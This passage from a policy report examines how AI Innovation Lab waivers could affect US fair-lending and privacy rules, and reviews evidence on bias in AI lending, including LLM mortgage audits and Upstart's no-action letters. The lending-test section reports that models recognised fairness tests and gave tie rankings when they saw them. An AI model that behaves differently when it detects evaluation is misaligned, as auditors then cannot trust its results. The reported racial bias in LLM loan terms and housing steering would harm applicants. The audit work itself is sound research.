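| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Notice and a chance to opt out before a firm shares personal data with many outside companies | The form of privacy notices; most specific duties on data security | CFPB (Regulation P); bank regulators, NCUA and FTC for security |
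| Fair Housing Act | No discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes | Detailed examples; a method for proving disparate impact | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) |

If the CFPB waived all of Regulation B for the bank that wanted to send rejected car-loan applicants to an online tool, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still forbid the bank to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. The bank would also still have to give each rejected applicant specific reasons. So the ACLU's warning that firms could make lending decisions "without providing notice about adverse actions" is too strong as a statement of law. The bank would no longer have to follow the provision about qualifying scores or keep application files for 25 months. The record-keeping duty matters because a woman who sues in the third year will need the file.

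Age is a partial exception because the statute relies on the regulation there. The Act lets a lender use a statistical credit system that considers age if the system is sound by the CFPB's standards (U.S. Code, 2011). It also forbids such a system from counting old age against an applicant. If the CFPB waived its testing standards, a lender might use age in a model with much less proof that it worked.

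The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act depends more on its regulation. Congress required data grouped by race, but it left the contents and form of the loan-by-loan records to the CFPB. Researchers need those records to compare Black and white applicants who had similar incomes and wanted similar loans. If a lender were excused from reporting them, its published totals could show a racial gap in refusals, but researchers could not use those totals to explain the gap.

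The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects rejected applicants fairly well on its own. If a credit report contributed to a refusal, the lender must tell the applicant, disclose the score it used and name the company that supplied the report. The Act does much less about old records. Its disposal section requires the bank regulators, the NCUA, the FTC, the SEC and the CFTC to write rules on how firms destroy them. A bank's duty to dispose of records properly comes from its regulator's rule, so a waiver of that rule could remove the duty entirely.

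The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act has the same weakness on a larger scale. It states that financial firms must protect customers' data and directs regulators to set the standards. Those standards contain a bank's specific duties, such as assessing risks and overseeing the companies that handle its data. Bank regulators call their standards guidelines but adopted them as appendices to their regulations, so a lab could probably waive them. The ACLU's warning that experiments could expose consumers' financial data is strongest for this law.

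On data security, an online lender's customers would be safer than a bank's, because the lender's duties come from an FTC rule and the FTC would have no lab through which to grant waivers. The rules on sharing data are harder for both kinds of firm to avoid, because the statute itself requires notice and a chance to opt out. But the statute's exceptions already let a bank send customer data to a company that runs an AI model on the bank's behalf.

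No lab could waive the Fair Housing Act. HUD writes the rules under the Act, and it is not one of the six agencies. A bank might argue that its regulator "enforces" HUD's rules when examiners check mortgages for discrimination. That argument is weak, and even if it succeeded, HUD and the courts could still apply the Act.

The clearest civil rights duty that a lab could waive outright comes from a rule outside these five laws. The same six agencies adopted it in 2024 for automated valuation models, the software that estimates what a home is worth. Congress had required controls on accuracy, manipulation and conflicts of interest, and had let the agencies add others. They added a requirement for controls to ensure that the models comply with anti-discrimination law. If a lab waived that requirement, a biased valuation could still be illegal, but the bank would no longer need a system for catching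 it. This example comes closest to the ACLU's warning about firms building products without "considering the potential for discrimination".

### What disparate impact rules remain

Regulation B no longer contains the protection most relevant to AI lending, the prohibition on disparate impact. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule or model that looks neutral but has no adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

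Federal agencies moved away from disparate impact in 2025 and 2026. The dates below come from the CFPB's rule, an August notice from HUD (2026), and National Law Review's *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says Workforce Data Can Still Prove Intent* (2026).

| Date | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | President Trump | Executive Order 14281 sets a policy of ending disparate-impact liability as far as possible |
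| December 2025 | Justice Department | Removes it from rules for recipients of federal funds |
| January 2026 | HUD | Proposes to delete its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act |
| July 2026 | CFPB | Amended Regulation B takes effect for lenders |
| September 2026 | Small Business Administration | Removes it from rules for businesses that receive its assistance |

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. A lender still breaks the rule if it deliberately uses a neutral fact, such as a postcode, as a stand-in for race.

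The CFPB has abolished the test for all lenders, so none of them needs a waiver from it. If a bank's car-loan model unintentionally and needlessly refused more Black applicants, the CFPB would already regard the model as lawful. This weakens the opponents' case a little, because Section 509 could not remove a protection that no longer exists, but it also weakens the supporters' case, because lenders have one less rule to escape. But the labs would have no expiry date, so lenders could ask for a waiver if a later CFPB restored the test.

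The CFPB's reading of the Act may not survive. The bureau argues that the Act bans discrimination without mentioning the effects of a lender's actions, and that the old rule relied on congressional reports instead of the law's wording. According to one of those reports, from the Senate in 1976, courts and agencies were free to look at "the effects of a creditor's practices". The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) replies that regulators and courts had accepted disparate impact for 50 years, and that Congress amended the Act several times in that period and left that standard in place.

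The history favors the Center's position, but the Supreme Court has lately given more weight to wording. The Court has never decided the question for this Act. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in May 2026 to overturn the new rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the CFPB may well win there.

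Mortgage applicants are in a stronger position because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and HUD cannot undo that by deleting its own rules. HUD proposed doing so in January, and the proposal was still pending in August. The existing rules, which date from 2013, put part of the burden of proof on the lender, so repealing them would make cases less predictable but would not end them. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advised lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, since they could still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

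The National Consumer Law Center lists the parts of Regulation B that the CFPB did not change: adverse action notices, record-keeping, appraisals, the rules on spouses and the limits on what a lender may ask. In 2026, a waiver of Regulation B would mostly waive these provisions.

### Who could still sue

Section 509 would restrict only the six agencies. Borrowers, the Justice Department, HUD, the FTC and the states could still enforce any law they can enforce now.

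A rejected applicant can sue over a violation of any requirement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, including the CFPB's regulations. She might even argue that the waived part of Regulation B still bound the lender, because Section 509 describes approval only as a limit on what agencies may enforce. The lender would respond that a waived rule imposes no requirement, and the text doesn't settle the question.

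Her remedies are modest. Under the U.S. Code, she can recover her actual losses, her legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, total punitive damages are limited to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If all 50,000 applicants in the bank's test had a good claim, each would receive at most $10 in punitive damages.

A rejected loan applicant has five years to sue, but she must first suspect that something went wrong, and the lender's specific reasons for refusing her are often her first clue. If the lender says her income was too low when it was not, she can take that error to a lawyer. Private lawsuits would therefore be a poor substitute for agency enforcement if the agency had waived the rule requiring lenders to give specific reasons.

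The Justice Department can sue a lender that discriminates repeatedly, and all of the six agencies except the FHFA must refer such cases to it. Section 509 would not change that duty, but an agency that had excused a lender from keeping records would have fewer cases to refer, and the department's policy now opposes disparate-impact claims. HUD handles complaints about housing and mortgages, though the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that HUD also gives priority to intentional discrimination. The FTC could probably enforce even the waived part of Regulation B against an online lender, because Section 509 does not restrict the FTC.

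State attorneys general are the most likely to bring a disparate-impact case. On 17 September 2026, two days after the Senate vote, 14 of them issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and housing (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026). Every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, by the National Consumer Law Center's count, and California has seven. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act preserves these laws unless they conflict with it, and the CFPB cannot find a conflict where the state law protects applicants better. An applicant who wins under both the federal Act and a state law must choose one set of damages.

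States could also sue national banks. In 2009 the Supreme Court let New York's attorney general sue to enforce the state's fair lending law against national banks, but barred him from demanding their records without going to court. A bank might argue that a state lawsuit would frustrate the federal purpose of its AI test. That argument is the closest Section 509 comes to the override of state law that the Consumer Federation of America warned about. It looks weak, since the section would limit only six federal agencies and doesn't mention the states.

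### Whether an approval could be a defence

Waiving a regulation could come closer to waiving the statute itself because of a defence already in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender is not liable for anything it does in good faith in line with an "interpretation or approval" from an authorised CFPB official, even if the bureau later withdraws the approval or a court finds it invalid. The defence covers liability under the Act itself, including for failing to give specific reasons.

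Suppose the CFPB approved the bank's online tool as a substitute for the reasons that Regulation B requires. A woman who got no reasons sues under the statute, which nobody has waived, and the bank cites the approval in its defense. If the court accepts that defense, she loses, just as she would if the statute had been waived too.

The bank would have a decent case because the lab would be part of the CFPB, its officials would approve the project under published procedures, and the word "approval" also appears in the defence. In 2019, the CFPB used the defence for a similar purpose in a sandbox policy that offered lenders approvals under it.

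The woman's lawyer could argue that the defence protects lenders who relied on the CFPB's view of what the law requires, and that a waiver only excuses the bank from a rule whose meaning is already clear. The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B fits this argument because it explains the protection in terms of official interpretations, but it does not deal with approvals.

The defence mentions only the CFPB, so the OCC's approval would not help the bank, but the bank would need the CFPB's approval anyway for relief from Regulation B. The bank would have a weaker claim if its project were approved by default, because no official would have approved it. The defence would cover only what the CFPB had approved, so a bank with permission to use the online tool could not use the defence if its lending model discriminated by race. The defence also would not protect the bank under the Fair Housing Act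 or state law.

The CFPB could resolve most of this in the rules for its lab by stating whether a waiver counts as an approval under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress could do the same in one sentence. Opponents who want borrowers to keep their right to sue have more reason to ask Congress to say that a waiver is not an approval than to insist that the text already waives statutes.

### The four cases in the September letter

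In a letter to Senate leaders, Common Cause and others gave four examples of conduct they said would be legal under Section 509. The first two could become partly legal, but the last two would remain illegal as described.

The first is about a homeowner who says that racial bias lowered an appraisal. According to the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Provisions Included in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026), that act, a July 2026 law, directs regulators including HUD, the FHFA, and the departments of agriculture and veterans affairs to set standards for requests that a lender reconsider a valuation. The letter warns that a firm could obtain a waiver and ignore the homeowner.

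Of those four, only the FHFA would have a lab, so a firm could not get a waiver of the standards for mortgages that HUD or the other two departments insure or guarantee. It might get a waiver of the FHFA's standards for mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, if the FHFA issued them as a regulation. Those mortgages are a large part of the market, so the concern is reasonable. But The Close's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act Becomes Law* (2026) pointed out that agencies still had to write rules under much of the Act when it passed. The new process also provides only for a review, and Lower's *The ROAD to Housing Act Is Now Law*, a mortgage lender's guide, warns buyers that it does not guarantee a different value. The Fair Housing Act would still ban a racially biased appraisal.

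The letter's second and strongest example is a lender that gets permission to stop collecting data on applicants' race and ethnicity. The CFPB could waive the relevant parts of Regulation C, though the lender would also need relief from Regulation B, which separately requires many mortgage lenders to ask about race. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act would still require data grouped by race, but it gives applicants no right to sue, and the agencies that mainly enforce it would be the same ones that granted the waiver.

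Without data on race, a borrower would struggle to prove intentional discrimination as well as disparate impact. National Law Review notes that the Small Business Administration, while abandoning disparate impact, still accepted unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination. The lender's main obstacle would be showing why it was "essential" to stop asking about race, since a mortgage model can easily ignore the answers while the lender keeps them for regulators.

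In the third example, a lender gets a safe harbour from enforcement despite evidence that it unlawfully refused Black mortgage applicants who were as creditworthy as white ones. Section 509 gives no agency the power to grant such a safe harbour. Even if the CFPB waived Regulation B's ban on discrimination, the agencies could directly enforce the same ban in the statute it implements. The Justice Department and the applicants could enforce it too, and the applicants could also sue under the Fair Housing Act. The good-faith defence would help a lender only if the CFPB had approved the discrimination itself.

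A more realistic fear is that an agency might be slow to accept evidence of discrimination by a lending model it had approved, because the evidence would also show that its own review had failed. The agency could decline to act without giving the lender any legal protection. Regulators can already do that, but approving models through a lab would give them a new reason to.

The fourth example is a lender that offers only expensive, inferior products in areas with many Black and Latino applicants and keeps its best products for white areas. If the lender chose the areas because of race, this is reverse redlining, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still forbids it. The National Consumer Law Center says borrowers can help prove that a lender targeted them by showing where it advertised and opened branches. Older civil rights statutes also ban intentional discrimination in contracts and property,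 and no lab could waive any of these bans.

The case is harder if an AI model chose the areas because it predicted higher profits there, and nobody at the lender thought about race. Mortgage borrowers could bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. For car loans and credit cards, the CFPB now considers the same conduct lawful under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act unless someone intended to discriminate. It also narrowed Regulation B's ban on discouraging applicants, which used to cover a lender's practices as well as its statements. Such a lender would have little need for a waiver, because the CFPB has already relaxed the rules for every lender.

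## What AI lending has done for borrowers and to them

Whether borrowers need the rules that Section 509 could waive depends partly on how AI lending has affected them so far, and the evidence on that is mixed. Automated lending seems to be associated with smaller racial gaps in who gets a mortgage, but sometimes with wider gaps in price. In 2024, language models such as GPT-4 Turbo recommended worse terms for Black mortgage applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Tests of newer models have found little or no gap in loan decisions, but applicants' names were the only indication of race in those tests.

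Language models, the AI behind chatbots, rarely decide loans by themselves. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that language models usually do worse on tables of financial data than conventional credit models, which learn from past loans who tends to repay. The two kinds of model can go wrong in different ways.

### How a model that never sees race can produce unequal approval

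Federal law bars lenders from using race in a credit model. Approval rates can still differ by race, because the facts that predict repayment may be more common in one group than in another.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for car loans. The lender's model approves everyone with at least five years of credit history and refuses everyone else. Of the people with long histories, 95% repay. Of those with short histories, 80% would repay, which is too few for the lender to make money. Group A has 800 people with long histories and group B has 500, so the model approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. It refuses 400 people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 160 in group A.

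Now suppose the lender adds rent payments to the model. Half the people with short histories in each group have always paid their rent on time, and 95% of them would repay a loan. The lender can approve them too.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Long credit history | 800 | 500 |
| Short history, rent always on time | 100 | 250 |
| Approved by the first model | 80% | 50% |
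| Approved by the second model | 90% | 75% |

The second model halves the gap, and its loans are no riskier. A lender that knew about it and kept the first model would be denying loans to people in group B for no good reason, which is the kind of harm the disparate-impact test was meant to detect.

*Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) argues that data from outside the usual credit files could help people with short credit histories show they are creditworthy. Supporters of AI lending have such borrowers in mind when they talk about access. But a case in Massachusetts suggests that new data can also widen gaps between borrowers.

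### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its use of AI models to approve and price loans (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

Earnest's model included the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default on their loans. An applicant could therefore do worse because other people from the same college had defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and terms for one of Earnest's products.

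The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and that it trained them on arbitrary decisions by its staff. A separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The state said some of Earnest's adverse action notices were inaccurate, so applicants could not tell what was wrong with their credit.

Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule. It must also adopt written policies for its AI, set up a formal structure for overseeing it, and report regularly to the attorney general. The settlement was an "assurance of discontinuance", which replaces a court order, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). No court ruled on the allegations, and the state's announcement gave no figure for the racial gap.

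Earnest had used AI in lending since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). If the allegations are right, a lender can go years without running a basic test, even with the ordinary rules in force. This supports the opponents' view that firms need more supervision, but it also shows that the ordinary rules don't prevent this kind of harm by themselves.

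### What loan records show

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses records from another online lender, a large US platform whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. It compares the lender's profit from different groups of borrowers on 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019. If a lender judges risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn about the same. Higher profits from one group suggest that the lender is overcharging those borrowers for the risk they pose.

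The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers paid relatively little for their risk. Women paid too much for theirs, since the platform earned 9.1% on loans to them and 8.3% on loans to men.

The researchers then built their own model from the lender's data, leaving out race and sex as the law requires. It underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and sex corrected both errors, but it would also have cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

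This result counts against the assumption that a race-blind model must hurt Black borrowers. But it covers only one platform and relies on estimates of each borrower's race. It also covers prices but not refusals, and a lender could turn away creditworthy Black applicants without affecting its profit on the loans it made.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) found that differences in risk, such as lower credit scores, explained most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the study's data explained at least part of it. Government automated underwriting systems, which do not use race, also approved minority applicants less often than white ones. The car-loan example works the same way. However, real differences in credit scores may reflect past discrimination.

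Supporters can also cite *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which found that minority applicants had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white applicants, even with the same loan officer at the same bank. The gap in access was smaller where lenders used automated underwriting, but the gap in borrowing costs was slightly larger. The smaller access gap fits the idea that software leaves less room for a loan officer's prejudice, but it is only a correlation, and lenders that automate more may differ in other ways.

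Two older studies found a similar trade-off. Fuster and colleagues' *Predictably Unequal?* (2022) examined the effects of replacing a simpler mortgage model with machine learning. Prediction improved and lenders extended more credit overall, but gaps in interest rates between racial groups could widen, according to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026). The main cause was the new model's flexibility, which let it find patterns that the simpler one missed. Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found that algorithmic lenders reduced racial gaps but did not remove them, according to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026). Robert Bartlett also co-wrote the later study on personal loans, where the pricing error favoured Black borrowers, so the direction of the error evidently depends on the lender and the product.

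A model's effect on borrowers also depends on its training data. Training on repayment records can reveal that a lender used to refuse good customers, whereas a model trained to copy past approvals reproduces the lender's habits, good and bad. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai in which common AI models were trained on mortgage applications from 2019. Black applicants in that data were less likely to get approval, and the models amplified the bias. The Massachusetts complaint about Earnest's training data raised much the same problem.

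Some harm from automated lending has no clear connection to race. *Algorithms as Shadow Regulation* used 30 million applications for home purchase loans to study the software that Fannie Mae provides to lenders. The refusal rate jumped by 7.5 percentage points when debt payments reached half of an applicant's income. Freddie Mac's software produced no such jump. The study estimates that Fannie Mae's threshold pushes 40,000 households into more expensive loans. Fannie Mae could itself apply for a waiver through the FHFA's lab.

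### Searching for fairer models

Lenders can often find a fairer model if they look for one. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a set of interviews with people who do this work, found that many firms search for an alternative when a model fails their own tests for disparate impact. It also found that a few go much further, building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of their target.

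This is probably the best evidence that AI could help borrowers. Unlike a human loan officer, software can make the same decision in a thousand slightly different ways, so the lender can find the fairest one while giving up very little accuracy.

How hard a lender must look for a fairer model is less clear. The people interviewed said regulators had never told them which measure of fairness to use. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) notes that courts and regulators have described an acceptable alternative as "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or one that serves the same purpose. A fairer model that costs the lender 1% of its profit could meet the second description but not the first.

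An AI Innovation Lab could settle this for each project by making the search a condition of approval. Lenders have less legal reason to search on their own now that the CFPB has dropped disparate impact. Lenders need some estimate of applicants' race to measure the gap, so a waiver letting a mortgage lender stop collecting that data would make the search harder.

### Language models that judge mortgage applications

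Researchers can test a language model for racial bias by showing it the same application twice and changing only the applicant's race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025) used this method with 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022. The researchers made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores, and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

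The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The gap was larger for people with weak credit. On a loan of average size, a Black borrower with a fairly low credit score would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than an otherwise identical white borrower.

Stating the applicant's race makes the test unrealistic, since lenders aren't supposed to give a model that information. When the researchers instead used names associated with Black or white people, the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.10 points in rates, though both were still statistically significant. In a separate test on approved loans, with no mention of race, the model's rates showed no racial gap once the researchers accounted for credit risk.

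Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and reduced the gap in rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) examined the mortgage rates that five models gave and found that racial gaps generally shrank when the prompt contained more financial detail.

Three studies from 2026 give a more encouraging picture. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but do not speak for it, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with Black or white names. Their main model approved the two groups at similar rates. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. Small differences between groups held up only in hiring, where white men's names scored lowest. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five newer models in the same three fields.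 After correcting for the number of tests, they found no racial gap in any of their 36 planned comparisons.

| Study | Models | How race appeared | Result in lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Eight models available in April 2024, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Stated outright | All eight suggested higher rates for Black applicants |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | Names | No significant gap |
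| Morla and colleagues | Four models from two developers | Names | No consistent gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 | Names | No gap after correction |

Newer models do seem to have improved, and hiring tests also suggest this. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by about 2 percentage points. Several later models slightly favoured Black candidates, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

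But the newer lending tests are easier to pass than the 2024 experiment, because none of them stated an applicant's race. Vohra and Ravikiran also used only 12 lending profiles, and their test could have missed a small penalty when models ranked loan applicants. Models can also detect such tests. When the researchers showed them identical applications under different names, the models ranked them as ties and usually described the exercise as a check for bias, so the researchers relied on better-disguised comparisons for their rankings.

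A model can also give fair answers while containing biased associations. Tripathy and Buckmann found that racial information grew stronger as it passed through their main model, although it did not affect the final decisions. When they amplified that information, many decisions flipped. A bank that retrains a model after it passes a fairness test would be wise to test it again.

Bias can also enter before the loan decision. *MortarBench* (2026) tested AI agents on mortgage paperwork, including bank statements. Seven models labelled transfers from people with English names as foreign in 15.7% of cases, and the rate for non-English names was 58 percentage points higher. A purpose-built agent reduced the difference to 33 points. A lender that asked for extra documents whenever an agent labelled a transfer as foreign would burden some applicants much more than others, even if its final decisions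 were even-handed.

### Racial steering in housing searches

The September letter from nine civil rights, housing and consumer groups relied on a study of house hunting, not lending. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for steering, which means directing buyers of different races to different neighbourhoods. The researchers were at the National Fair Housing Alliance, which also signed the letter.

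The researchers told seven models to act as an estate agent in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York and recommend five zip codes. They described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race. Some prompts added preferences, such as good schools or a short commute, and some also asked the model to guess the buyer's priorities. The researchers collected 20,160 data points and checked whether models favoured areas where more residents shared the buyer's race.

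Its results cover about 250 combinations of model, city, race and prompt. The model significantly favoured areas with more residents of the buyer's race in 50 of them, and areas with fewer in 13. Chance alone would produce about 13 significant results in total, so it can't explain the pattern, but roughly three-quarters of the combinations showed no significant steering.

Common Cause and others told senators that leading commercial models steered Black buyers to areas of lower economic opportunity. The clearest support comes from Chicago, where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent Black families who wanted good schools and a safe area to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, and many of those zip codes were poor. The models sent other families with the same wishes mainly to the wealthier North Side. In Houston, however, once the prompt included a buyer's preferences, no model significantly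 steered Black buyers towards Black areas, and two steered them away.

Some of the results for white buyers may not reflect steering, because a model that recommended the same mostly white areas to everyone would produce the same pattern. In Houston, some models did favour whiter areas for Black and Hispanic buyers too.

The other models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Grok 2. All seven are old by late 2026, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested earlier versions and encourage others to repeat the work. *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test of GPT-4, had similar findings. Companies can add safeguards that a test of the model alone would miss. Zillow's *Breaking new ground in generative AI* describes a filter that the property website built to reduce the risk of steering.

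The study is only loosely connected to Section 509. None of the six agencies oversees estate agents, and no lab could waive the Fair Housing Act's ban on steering. The study would matter most if a bank wanted to offer home buyers an AI assistant that recommended neighbourhoods as well as mortgages.

### What the evidence says about products tested under a waiver

None of these studies followed a product operating under a waiver. The experiments tested models without the extra instructions, filters and staff that a bank would probably add. The loan records came from lenders that had to follow the ordinary rules, which in 2019 still included the CFPB's ban on disparate impact. Good results from those lenders don't show that they would have done as well without the rules.

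A large enough waiver trial could produce better evidence. If 5,000 of the 50,000 applicants in the car-loan test the bank wanted to run were Black, and the bank approved about half of all applicants, the agency could measure a racial gap in approvals to within about 1.5 percentage points. With a tenth as many applicants, the margin would be nearly 5 points, too wide to detect a gap as small as the one that remained in the mortgage study by Bhutta and his co-authors.

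The bank's two-year trial would also be too short to repeat the comparison of profits on personal loans, which needed three years of repayments. And the agency would never learn whether the people the bank refused would have repaid. It could get part of the answer by making the bank score every applicant with its old model as well, much as the online lender Upstart compared its model with a conventional one under its no-action letters.

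## What earlier waivers and sandboxes achieved

Upstart's two no-action letters are the closest American precedent for a Section 509 waiver. The company reported more approvals and lower prices than a conventional lending model would have produced, but its figures don't show that the letters caused the improvement. Britain's sandbox seems to have helped young firms raise money, and an AI programme in Utah has let a company do something state rules would otherwise have blocked. There is much less evidence on whether customers benefited.

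### The relief Upstart received

Upstart runs an online platform whose AI model approves and prices loans for banks and other lenders. The model adds facts such as education and job history to the usual credit data. By the time Upstart applied for its second letter, the model used more than 800 variables and had been trained on over nine million repayment events (Upstart, 2020).

In the first letter, issued in September 2017, CFPB staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart's model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B. The second letter, issued in November 2020, was firmer. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2020), the bureau itself would not bring a case against Upstart for 36 months, either for credit discrimination or under its powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices.

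The letters went further than Section 509 by covering a statute as well as a regulation. But they restrained only the CFPB, whereas a Section 509 approval would limit how all six agencies enforced the waived rule.

In return, Upstart reported to the bureau every quarter. It compared its model's decisions with those of a hypothetical "traditional" model, which used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* gave the main results after 22 months.

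| Measure | Upstart's model compared with the traditional one |
|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 27% more |
| Average annual interest and fees on approved loans | 16% lower |
| Approvals of people with credit scores of 620 to 660 | About twice as many |
| Approvals of people under 25 | 32% more likely |
| Approvals of people with incomes under $50,000 | 13% more likely |

Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested. The company later reported that its model produced 44% more approvals than the traditional model in 2019.

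These are large gains, but Upstart produced the figures from its own simulations, and the CFPB did not replicate them. Upstart also built the traditional model used as the benchmark, and a weak one would have made its own model look better.

The bigger problem is that the exercise compared two models, while assessing Section 509 requires comparing what happens with and without regulatory relief. Upstart launched its loans in 2014, three years before the first letter, and had been improving the model since. The bureau later acknowledged that other companies had similar models, and those companies had no letter. Borrowers would probably have had most of the benefit without the letters. The letters' clearest contribution was the reporting, without which the public might never have seen the figures.

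### The outside monitor

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this. On 1 December, the day after the CFPB's second letter, Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm test its model. The CFPB had not required this private arrangement.

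Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment that made minority-serving colleges equal to other colleges on average.

The law firm Relman Colfax found no evidence in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that any single variable was acting as a close substitute for race, national origin, sex or age. It did find that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. It also identified an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished.

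The CFPB's published results had shown no disparities that called for further analysis, but they compared the new model with a traditional one, while Relman Colfax compared the new model's approval rates across groups. Suppose the traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, while the new one approves 50% and 38%. Approval rates rise by about a quarter for both groups, so the new model compares well with the old one. But it still approves Black applicants only 76% as often as white applicants, and Relman Colfax treated any ratio below 90% as a reason to look for a fairer model.

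The gap doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. As Relman Colfax explained in an earlier report, the firm measured it without adjusting for applicants' creditworthiness.

Upstart accepted nearly all of the recommendations from its monitor, Relman Colfax, but the two could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. Suppose Upstart's model scores 80 on an accuracy test, with a margin of error from 78 to 82, and a fairer model scores 79. Relman Colfax would have accepted the fairer model because 79 is within that range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the models directly. Two models tested on the same loans tend to make many of the same errors, so a direct comparison can show that a one-point loss is real even when each score is uncertain.

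Upstart had the better method for deciding whether a difference exists. The monitor, Relman Colfax, made a stronger point when it argued that a real difference can still be too small to matter. The alternative model predicted defaults essentially as well as Upstart's, though Upstart also needed to predict who would repay early. Upstart replied that the investors who fund its loans are very sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might agree with Upstart, but warned that lenders would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model under such a strict standard.

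The CFPB was well placed to settle this dispute. Its 2020 letter required Upstart to research less discriminatory models that "meet legitimate business needs", according to the law firm Cadwalader, and the dispute was about how to interpret that phrase. By the time the arrangement ended, the bureau had received almost five years of reports from Upstart. Yet in 2024 the monitor was still asking regulators to explain when lenders should adopt such models.

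### Why the arrangement ended

On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model. Its no-action letter required notice of such changes, and the bureau wanted time to review them. Upstart asked the bureau to end the letter instead, and the bureau did so in June. The Congressional Research Service says the bureau rescinded the letter, which is formally correct but omits that Upstart requested it.

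Upstart evidently valued a quick update more than protection from the CFPB. Any agency running an AI lab would face the same difficulty, because lenders revise their models often and approvals soon go out of date. A firm may drop the waiver, and the extra reporting with it, if the agency insists on reviewing each revision, but without those reviews the agency may end up protecting a model it has never examined.

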